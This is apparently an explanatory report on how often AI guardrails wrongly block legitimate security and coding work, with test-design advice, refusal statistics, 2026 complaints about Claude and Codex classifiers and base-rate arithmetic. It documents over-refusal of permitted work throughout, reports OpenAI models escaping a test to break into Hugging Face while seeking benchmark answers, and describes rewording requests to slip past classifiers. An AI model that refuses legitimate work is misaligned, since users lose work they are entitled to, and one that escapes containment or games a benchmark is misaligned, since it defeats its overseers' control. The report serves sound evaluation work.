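Ordinary programming seems to cause few refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) describes a test in which six models received 731 harmless coding tasks under five existing sets of protective measures, and no model refused a task on safety grounds. The researchers' own security instructions did cause some refusals. Under one set, which an AI had distilled from records of past failures, Qwen3 refused 16.3% of the tasks. A company that adds security rules to its coding assistant's standing instructions may therefore be causing some of the assistant's wrongful refusals.

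None of these newer tests compared plain and encoded versions of the same request. Users' complaints suggest that blocks are common in some kinds of work, but a rate can't be calculated from them. A company that wants to know the rate for its own encoded data has to measure it.

### Designing a test

A good test starts with a random sample of past tickets, including ones that nobody took to an AI system. A sample of complaints would contain only requests that had already failed. If malware analysts and web developers both use the system, the sample needs enough tickets from each group to report their results separately.

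Public test sets are a poor substitute for a company's own tickets, because the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the set. The six models Jordan tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. The makers of both sets labeled all these prompts harmless.

Testers should replace live passwords and tokens with expired or invented ones of the same format before sending anything. Writing "REDACTED" instead would protect the secret but also remove the text that a credential filter reacts to.

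Next, two or three experts should decide independently whether each task is harmless under the provider's published rules. They should do this before the first run so that the results can't sway them. Some disagreement is normal. In *CyberDualEval*, any two experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Tasks the experts disagree on belong in a separate group, since blocking one may not be a mistake.

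Each task then needs a plain and an encoded version. In the encoded version, only the data is encoded, and the question stays in ordinary English, as a real user would write it. For example, if a ticket contains a log line with a base64 command, the encoded version keeps the line unchanged and the plain version shows the decoded command in the same place. Decoding can make a block less likely, but it can also make one more likely, because it may expose a word such as "bypass". A malware sample has no plain version, but a tester can compare its hex with the output of a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions.

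Two checks keep the comparison fair. A line such as "The following is base64" can cause refusals by itself, so if the encoded version includes one, the test needs a third version with that line and the plain data. Asking the model to decode the data in a separate session shows whether it can read the encoding. Without this check, a tester could mistake inability for caution. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused every request in a mathematical bold alphabet, harmful or not, because it could not read the letters.

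Testers should run each version several times, each time in a new session. Even with the models' random sampling turned off, Zhang and colleagues saw 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts change when they repeated a run. Testers should also decide beforehand how to combine the runs, for example by counting a version as blocked if at least two of three runs are blocked. They should keep the model version and settings the same throughout, and alternate plain and encoded requests so that any change on the provider's side affects both equally.

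A test like this can set off account-level guardrails, such as OpenAI's additional checks, which would distort the remaining results. It is safer to tell the provider beforehand and to use an account that nobody needs for daily work.

Record each kind of outcome separately, because each has a different remedy:

| Outcome | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Useful answer | An expert could use it to work on the ticket |
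| Refusal | The model declines in its own words, with no policy category in the response |
| Classifier block | The response carries a policy category or a policy error code |
| Fallback | A different model from the one requested wrote the answer |
| Degraded answer | The model replies but ignores the data or gives only general advice |
| Other failure | The company's gateway, a credential filter or a timeout stopped the request |

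The technical fields in the response identify most blocks and fallbacks. People need to read the replies to find the rest, because a search for refusal phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% according to such a search, but 20.9% according to two AI judges that read the replies. The search's figure was higher because the model often opened with an apology and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

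Testers should also record how far an agent got before it was blocked. In *CyberDualEval*, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals came immediately, but Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens before it was stopped. A late block wastes more time and money than an early one and may leave changes half-finished.

### Comparing encoded and plain requests

Suppose a company tests 200 tasks in both versions and gets these invented results:

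| | Plain version blocked | Plain version answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded version blocked | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Encoded version answered | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The guardrails blocked 24 of the 200 encoded versions (12%) and 10 of the 200 plain ones (5%), a difference of 7 percentage points. Of the 200 tasks, 178 had the same result in both versions, 18 were blocked only when encoded, and 4 were blocked only when plain, so the difference is (18 − 4) / 200.

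McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain a gap like this. It uses only the 22 tasks whose two versions had different results. If encoding had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either version. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, would then be 0.0043, or about 1 in 230, so chance is a poor explanation.

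A common shortcut for larger samples squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 = 8.9

Values above 3.84 correspond to a probability below 5%, the usual cutoff. The exact calculation is better to report here because so few pairs differ.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

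0.07 ± 1.96 × √(22 − 14²/200) / 200

which runs from 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The company can be fairly confident that encoding leads to more blocks on work like this, but it can't tell whether encoding adds 3 blocks per hundred requests or 11.

A small test may be unable to show a statistically significant difference between the two versions. If only five pairs have different outcomes, even a 5–0 split in either direction would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. With six such pairs, the probability of a 6–0 split falls to 3.1%. If a company expects outcomes to differ in only 2% of tasks, it needs about 300 pairs to get six that differ, and more if the differences won't all go in the same direction.

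### When a test finds no blocks

Suppose a company sends 300 different harmless requests and none is blocked. The true block rate could still be about 1%. If the guardrails block a share p of such requests, the probability that all 300 get through is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. A rate much above 1% would make this result unlikely, but any lower rate fits it reasonably well.

When a test finds no wrong refusals, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. The limit is 1% for 300 requests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no wrong refusals. For a company that sends 2,000 similar requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 wrong blocks daily, and a 300-request test could still find none.

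The rule assumes that requests are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. A hundred tasks run three times each are closer to 100 independent requests than to 300, and the limit for 100 is 3%. In the Splunk investigation, the GPT-5.6 models had no refusals in 93 runs, but those runs covered only 31 questions, so the true refusal rate on similar questions could still be as high as 9%.

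## What users reported in 2026 and what the blocks cost

User complaints show what happens when a block interrupts real work, rather than how often guardrails stop a chosen set of test requests. In 2026 the main complaints followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April, a series of flags on OpenAI's coding agent Codex between May and July, the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, and an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

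A complaint that quotes the exact error message is good evidence that a guardrail stopped a particular request, but complaints alone can't show how often this happens. Suppose users file 30 reports in a month. If one blocked user in ten files a report, about 300 users were blocked, but if only one in a hundred does, about 3,000 were. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of harmless requests that month, which only the provider knows. Complaints can increase because a product has gained users or because people have learned from a news story where to complain. The people who complain believe the block was wrong, but outsiders can rarely see enough of the session to check.

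### Claude Opus 4.7 in April

In April 2026 the technology site The Register found more than 30 complaints on Claude Code's public GitHub issue tracker about usage-policy blocks on apparently harmless work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The blocked material included a cybersecurity lab exercise and prompts in Russian. Some users said that Anthropic had approved them for security work but that the approval had no effect on the guardrail when they used the API.

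There were only two or three such reports a month in mid-2025, according to *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026). Yurukusa, a Claude Code user, indexes the complaints and sells a monthly digest about them. SC Media dates the start of the increase to October 2025, so Opus 4.7 can't explain all of it.

Better evidence against the new model comes from Cursor, a coding tool that passes its users' requests to Anthropic and other providers. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor's support staff said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and that they were seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". Cursor has an interest in blaming its supplier, but unlike a single user, it sees blocks across many customers.

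Some of the blocked tasks on the forum had no obvious connection to security. One user was writing a work scheduler for a factory assembly line, according to *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. Cursor said this happened because the filter looks at the whole chat and the codebase. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user reported blocks on changing a setting from true to false and on writing "Hello, world!". The same simple prompt failed more and more often as the user repeated it. That also suggests a cause outside the prompt, although the user gave two different model versions and didn't show what else the request contained.

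Only one of these threads, *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, mentions data that people can't read directly. A reply says the same error had appeared when someone put huge binary files into a prompt. The original poster didn't know what had caused the block, so the only evidence of a link to binary data is one forum member's recollection.

The fullest first-hand account is *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* by Helton (2026), a security practitioner. He asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at certain points. He received an error message that the request had triggered "restrictions on violative cyber content". The block may not have been a simple mistake by the classifier, because Helton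 writes about red-team work, in which professionals imitate attackers, and a script that runs automatically is also useful to an intruder.

The error message shown to users like Helton linked to a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the guardrails for approved security professionals, and suggested switching to a Sonnet model from May 2025 if the blocks continued. Anthropic approved Helton for the program a few days later.

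### OpenAI Codex from May to July

Two guardrails caused the complaints about Codex. The first is a classifier that monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the GPT-5.3-Codex model, says that flagged traffic is sent to the less capable GPT-5.2 and that the user sees a notice. The second, called auto-review or Guardian, is an AI reviewer that approves or denies certain actions by the agent, such as leaving its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without asking for approval.

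Most of the complaints were about the classifier. A blogger who covers Codex, Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantial reports on the issue tracker between April and July. In some of them, Codex hid the whole response and warned the user that the account had been flagged. These are five of the cases he cites:

| Issue | Date | Work | Reported consequence |
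|---|---|---|---|
| 22988 | By 19 May | Normal use of a Pro account | Flags, and a block on the verification meant to remove them |
| 23381 | 19 May | Government software development | Work blocked |
| 28015 | Between May and July | Maintaining code on the user's own computer | Repeated interruptions |
| 32225 | July | Defensive security work | Codex app "operationally unusable" |
| 32468 | 11 July | Authorized defensive work on local code | Responses repeatedly hidden |

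Vaughan also lists terms that he believes set off the classifier, including "token", "payload", "HTTP 403" (the web's code for a forbidden request) and "HMAC" (a code computed with a secret key that lets a server check whether a message is genuine). A developer repairing a login system could easily use all four in one message. Vaughan concludes that the classifier reacts to combinations of terms rather than their meaning, but he can't see how it scores a conversation. His examples also involve the word "token" in a request, not an encoded string, so they are evidence only about security vocabulary.

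In August, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that flags persisted across unrelated sessions, even after the user logged out. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) wrote that repeated flags could cause every request from an account to fall back to GPT-5.2 until the user went through OpenAI's verification program, Trusted Access for Cyber, or the restriction expired.

OpenAI said it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It asked users to report mistakes with the `/feedback` command and said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. According to Vaughan, an OpenAI engineer replying to one of the issues confirmed that the company trains the classifier on users' reports.

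The July incident involved auto-review. On 9 July OpenAI released Codex 0.144.0 with new instructions for the reviewer. According to Vaughan, the reviewer then treated ordinary git pushes to private repositories as data theft. A git push uploads a developer's changes to a shared copy of the code. Vaughan adds that the reviewer mistook password-replacement scripts for password theft and the publishing of software packages for a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in software that others install.

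The mistake is plausible because OpenAI designed auto-review to block actions such as sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, and a push does send private data to another computer. Whether the push is theft depends on who controls the destination, which the command alone may not show.

On 13 July, four days after the release, OpenAI restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2. In the release note, as Vaughan quotes it, OpenAI said it was "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the instructions had made the reviewer worse. This confirms that something went wrong, but only Vaughan gives the details about git pushes, and he is not always reliable on OpenAI's rules. For example, he writes that Trusted Access covers only individuals, not organizations, but OpenAI lets companies request it for a whole team.

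OpenAI has since said that it watches for such problems by tracking how often the reviewer rejects actions, how often users override it and which commands it frequently flags. A sudden increase in rejected git pushes should show up in those figures before many users complain.

Some users reported losing their accounts. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer writes that OpenAI deactivated a Pro account on 21 June after the team used Codex to scan its own app for vulnerabilities, and then rejected the appeal. The user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reports losing an account despite being approved for Trusted Access. Another user, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, reports building a web page editor and then receiving a warning too vague to show what had caused it. All three descriptions come from the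 users themselves, and scanning one's own app can look much like scanning someone else's.

### Claude Fable 5 in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with deliberately cautious classifiers and suspended the model later that month. The technology site KOCPC later wrote that many security researchers had complained about models such as Fable blocking defensive and investigative questions. Firmer evidence comes from independent testing by Vals AI, which evaluates models and reported blocks on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it sent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) on DeepLearning.AI. But test questions are not a sample of ordinary security work, and Kassianik and colleagues found that Fable 5 rarely refused log analysis.

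Anthropic apologized that month, mainly for adding hidden guardrails that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. Users had objected that they couldn't tell when these guardrails were active. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers, and said it was working to reduce them as fast as possible.

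Willison quotes a statement that explains why visibility might have this effect. Users can probe a visible guardrail to learn what gets through, so it has to be harder to evade. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. Hidden guardrails would therefore block users less often, but users might mistake those blocks for poor work by the model. The cybersecurity guardrails were already visible, so this change did not directly affect them.

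Complaints about Claude continued with later models. Users said Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Some of these blocks may be deliberate, even when the work is harmless. Anthropic now says that anyone can use its general models for secure code review, fixing known issues, finding vulnerabilities in their own source code and sorting security alerts, but that other security work, such as malware analysis, requires verified access.

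### The Hugging Face investigation

The most serious case involved logs and attack code from a real intrusion. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The disclosure describes what happened when its staff used AI to investigate.

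The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Some were decoys, and others showed which passwords and keys it had touched. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events and separate the real damage from the decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code an exploit delivers) and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its programs. The commercial models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

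The disclosure did not name the models. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a technical report on 27 July identified them as Claude Opus and Fable and said the guardrails had treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. The investigators also needed to decode payloads and list the stolen credentials, so of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to involving encoded data. But the logs mixed encoded content with readable attack commands, and nobody has reported testing the two separately, so the guardrails might have blocked the same material in plain text.

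Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and said such work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It said it was not arguing against guardrails on hosted models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

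Anthropic lists log analysis and malware reverse engineering among the tasks that should be allowed on Fable 5, so at least some of these blocks appear to be false positives by the company's standard. The public accounts don't show whether a classifier stopped the requests or the models refused them. The answer would affect the remedy, because a provider can loosen a classifier for one customer without retraining the model.

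In August, David Bianco of Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, used the incident to argue that security teams face a "safety penalty" when guardrails stop their work. Many retellings of the case now come from his article, but it doesn't report a second incident. Bianco writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face gave no figure for any delay and stressed how quickly it had finished. The failed requests and the switch must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much.

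### What a block costs the user

The mildest consequence of a wrongful block is having to try again. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one Cursor user pointed out that rewording a request until it gets through takes extra rounds and paid credits, even when the request was legitimate. Cursor's staff suggested removing files on logins, encryption and network protocols from the context. If the fault is in the login code, the model then has to answer without seeing that code.

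To avoid blocks, Vaughan recommends writing "credential-leak issue" instead of "token exfiltration vulnerability" and declaring in a project file that all the work is defensive. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that neither step is reliable. They studied models' trained refusals, though, so a different word might still avoid triggering a particular classifier.

A block can do more harm by making the whole session unusable. Yurukusa describes Claude Code users who were blocked while flashing firmware onto their own circuit boards, auditing their own servers or hardening their own software. After that, even "ok" or "continue" failed. In one case, the trigger was apparently a command that printed a 17,000-line blocklist. The user had to start a new session and lost any unfinished work.

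Yurukusa argues that users who start a new session after a block pay twice, once for the tokens in the blocked request and again for the tokens needed to give the new session the same background. The amount can be large when an agent has been working for a long time, as with the late blocks on Opus 4.8 in *CyberDualEval*. A user who wants a refund needs the request ID from each blocked turn, and yurukusa advises asking specifically for the cost of both the false positive and the rebuilt session.

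These reports show that sessions became unusable, but not why. On one page, yurukusa blames security terms that build up over a conversation and recommends keeping such discussion separate. On another, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, yurukusa writes that the June blocks did not depend on vocabulary, because they hit ordinary edits and even "hi". There may have been two different faults. Moving to a clean session is reasonable in either case, but avoiding security terms may not prevent the blocks.

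During an intrusion, delay can matter more than tokens, because the attacker may still be active while the analyst rewords a request, looks for another model or does the work by hand. It is usually too late to apply for verified access at that point. Helton waited a few days, and Vaughan mentions waits of several business days or even weeks.

### The cost of a weaker answer

Agents' Last Exam, a test that gives AI agents long tasks with checkable results, provides the best available estimate of how much a fallback hurts the user. When the testers ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, its guardrails intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over those tasks partway through.

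| Model or combination | Tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Those it completed itself | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | Those diverted by the guardrails | 17.6% |
| Fable 5 with fallbacks | Both groups combined | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Apparently those Fable 5 completed itself | 15.8% |

The pass rate was 5.2 percentage points lower on the diverted tasks. The two rates are for different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the fallback alone. The guardrails mostly diverted science questions, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. If they were harder, Fable 5 would also have done worse on them, and part of the gap would not be due to Opus 4.8.

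The diverted tasks were probably no harder than the others for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% in the comparison based on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 24.0% in the one based on both groups combined. They could still have been harder for Claude. If the 15.8% for Opus 4.8 is for the tasks that Fable 5 completed, Fable 5 scored 7 percentage points higher on the same tasks. That comparison is fairer, but it covers only tasks without a fallback.

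Fable 5 also began those tasks, so the 17.6% doesn't measure Opus 4.8 alone. Fable 5 may have done useful work before the switch, or left Opus 4.8 with a half-finished plan that was hard to continue. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined score should be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or 21.0%. The reported 22.0% would match a diverted share of about 15%, so the figures may not all cover the same set of tasks.

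A proper measurement would have Fable 5 attempt the diverted tasks with its classifiers switched off, which Anthropic can do but outside testers can't. The measurement would also need to use security tasks, because Agents' Last Exam covers many other kinds of work and has no separate result for logs, malware or encoded data.

Getting no answer is usually much worse than getting a weaker one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. Users still need to know which model answered. Claude Code recorded the switch between models in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs for it. An analyst who misses the switch might conclude that a sample is harmless because a weaker model failed to find anything in it.

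### Moving to a less restricted model

Some users respond to blocks by switching to another model, as Hugging Face did. Bianco recommends that security teams keep control over what their AI may do, and he describes several ways to do so. A team that runs a model on its own hardware chooses its guardrails, but the processors are expensive and can take months to obtain, and few security teams have people who know how to run them. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting models is its business.

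A team can rent computing capacity to run a model of its choice instead of buying hardware. Bianco warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce and that shared capacity may bring back the provider's guardrails and the worry about who can see the data. The team could also keep using a leading commercial model and have a gateway send only the blocked requests to a smaller model that the team controls. This costs less at the start, but the team has to maintain two systems and check that both interpret requests the same way. Bianco also suggests that companies in one industry could share a model, though they would have to agree on rules for it and might all need it during the same attack.

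A provider's guardrails may stop an employee's harmful request as well as an analyst's legitimate one, so a company that runs a less restricted model also becomes responsible for deciding who may use it and for what. Bianco proposes that the company using the model keep guardrails but control them itself. He advises teams to begin by measuring how often their current model refuses requests. That would show how much work is affected, but the team would still need to find out which refusals were wrong, since some may be justified.

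## Working out how many blocks are wrong

A guardrail's false positive rate doesn't show what share of the flagged requests were harmless. When harmful requests are very rare, that share can be above 98% even if the false positive rate is 0.5%.

### From three rates to precision

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. It depends on the base rate of harmful requests (b), the false positive rate (f) and the detection rate (d), which is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flags.

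Out of all requests, a share b × d are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless and flagged. Dividing the first share by the sum of both gives the precision:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag.

Take an invented service that receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its guardrail blocks whatever it flags, detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.5%:

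| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 950 / 50,945, or about 1.9%, so the guardrail wrongly blocks roughly 53 requests for every one it blocks correctly. It still classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly.

Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. For half the blocks to be correct, the guardrail would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

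In a 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered much less. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions at the stricter false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the limit on such systems is how well they suppress false alarms. He assumed the base rate rather than measuring it, but the conclusion holds for any rare event.

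Axelsson worried mainly about the person who answers the alarms. He took studies of power stations and factories to suggest that most operators would distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time. An AI guardrail usually acts on its own flags, so its mistakes mostly harm the user. Where staff do review flags, Axelsson's concern about distrust applies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists limited precision as a remaining risk, because false positives add to the review work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

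### The missing base rate

No AI provider appears to have published the share of its cybersecurity requests that are harmful. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate precision, and the result depends heavily on what they assume. With the same detection rate and false positive rate as before, the invented service would get these results:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision | Wrong blocks per 10 million requests |
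|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 49,995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.0% | 49,950 |
| 1 in 100 | 65.7% | 49,500 |
| 8 in 100 | 94.3% | 46,000 |

The number of wrong blocks barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom. A provider could therefore truthfully report that 94% of its blocks were correct while blocking almost as many harmless requests as a provider with only 1.9% of its blocks correct.

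The 8% in the last row comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions. The paper takes the figure from the rate of malicious user queries and acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. The 8% is 800 times the base rate in the first row, and no published data on cybersecurity requests shows which is closer to the actual rate.

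Providers can estimate such rates when they choose to. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the distribution of real conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 1 violation in 2,100. But harassment may be more or less common than attempted cyberattacks. The estimate also covers the model's outputs rather than users' requests, so when the model refuses a harmful request, the output counts as safe.

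Figures on banned accounts don't give the base rate either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity during one year. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and it gives no total number of accounts for comparison. Anthropic also reports about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025, and about 1,700 overturned bans. These figures cover bans for any reason and don't measure blocked requests.

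OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives a rare direct measurement of precision, the share of flags that are correct, for a monitor that looks for harmful or high-risk cybersecurity content. On user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of what it should have caught, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. On the model's responses, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and requests near the boundary between low and high risk.

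Precision in everyday use could be higher, because most requests are easier to judge, or lower, because fewer are harmful. The false positive rate also can't be calculated from these figures, because OpenAI did not report what share of the test cases were harmful or high-risk. If one in five were, the monitor flagged about 33% of the remaining prompts, but if one in twenty were, it flagged about 7%.

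The test also counted a flag as correct if the request was "high risk dual-use", a category that includes complex exploitation techniques. An authorized penetration tester can easily send such a request, so the share of flags that caught someone who meant harm may have been lower than 37.1%.

Companies' internal security alerts give an idea of how low precision can fall. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers about 73,000 alerts that AI tools and agents set off. The analysts classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off, and 0.02% as real attacks, which would be about 15 alerts. Precision is therefore close to 6% if every genuine risk counts as a correct alert, but 0.02% if only attacks do. These alerts came from employers' security software, so the percentages don't apply to AI providers' guardrails.

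### What an average hides

An average false positive rate can look low while one group of users has a very high one. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests on the invented service come from technical users, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 20% of those but only 0.3% of the rest:

| | Harmless requests | False positive rate | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical users | 99,990 | 20% | 19,998 |
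| Everyone else | 9,899,010 | 0.3% | 29,697 |
| All users | 9,999,000 | 0.497% | 49,695 |

The average rate of wrong blocks is still about 0.5%, but technical users now receive 40% of them. A request from a technical user is 67 times as likely to be wrongly blocked as a request from anyone else.

The average is also a poor guide to progress. Halving the rate for everyone else would lower the average from 0.50% to 0.35% without helping technical users. Halving the rate for technical users would lower it only to 0.40%.

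The 20% figure is invented, but tests on difficult prompts show that gaps this large are possible. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of everyday prompts and 31% of security-related ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that low false-blocking rates on one benchmark did not hold for legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Some of the better detectors blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests, or 13% to 26%. Neither study measured rates in ordinary traffic or gave a separate rate for base64 or hex.

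Providers may have good reason to examine technical requests more closely, because harmful requests may be more common among them. In the extreme case, all 1,000 harmful requests on the invented service would look like technical work. Of the 20,948 blocks on such requests, 950 would then be correct, a precision of 4.5%, while every block on other users' requests would be wrong. Technical users would still have a far larger share of their requests wrongly blocked than other users would.

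Guru and colleagues found that 64.7% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to disguise files or information, with techniques such as base64 encoding. How strongly this behavior indicates misuse by a new user depends on how many legitimate users do the same. If 5% of them do, an account that shows the behavior is about 13 times as likely to be misused (64.7 / 5). If 1 in 10,000 accounts is misused overall, about 1 in 770 of the accounts that show the behavior would be, so nearly all of them would be legitimate.

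The 5% is a guess, and the 64.7% may be too high. Anthropic found the accounts partly through automated safeguards, which may be better at detecting attackers who disguise their code. The category also covers people who asked for help hiding malicious code, which is different from asking what an encoded string in a log means.

### From one request to a whole session

Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long session. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, the chance that 100 independent harmless requests all get through is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, leaving a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. A coding agent can easily make 100 requests while working on one task.

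Rates per session and per request aren't comparable, as the same calculation shows. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards activate in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. If every session had 20 independent requests, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests trigger the safeguards. With 100 requests, it would be about 0.05%.

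But requests are not independent, because a string from earlier in the conversation can trigger a block again on each new request. If wrong blocks always came in runs of ten, the same average rate of 0.5% per request would affect about 5% of 100-request sessions instead of 39%, but each affected user would be blocked ten times.

Differences between users also affect how many of them get at least one wrong block. In the example with technical users, about 27% of all users would have at least one in 100 requests, even if each person's requests were independent. Technical users would have an 89% chance of a wrong block within ten requests and an almost 100% chance within 100.

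A flag can also make later blocks more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users already flagged as potentially high risk. If the flag was wrong, the user may get more refusals on other harmless work.

Independence also matters to the provider, because repeated flags are a common reason for restricting an account. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and the guardrail flags 95% of an attacker's requests but only 0.5% of anyone else's. After one flagged request, the probability that the user is an attacker is 1.9%. If a second, independent request is also flagged, the probability rises to 78%. But if the second flag comes from the same log excerpt as the first, the probability stays at 1.9%. For a technical user whose harmless requests are flagged 20% of the time, the probability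 is only about 0.2% even after two independent flags.

Layers of guardrails overlap in a similar way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 8% with no safeguard added. The rate was 26% with a guard model and 39% with a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse. If these two safeguards were independent, together they would stop 55% of the prompts. But both figures include prompts that the model refuses anyway, so they may well overlap. If each safeguard stopped the same prompts in combination as it did alone, the combined rate could be anywhere from 39% to 65%. A provider has to test the safeguards together to find the actual rate.

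### When a doubtful block is worth it

A block can be justified even if the request is probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and H the harm that a block prevents if it is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and allowing the request has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

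p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. In one of its examples, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be much greater than the harm from annoying a customer.

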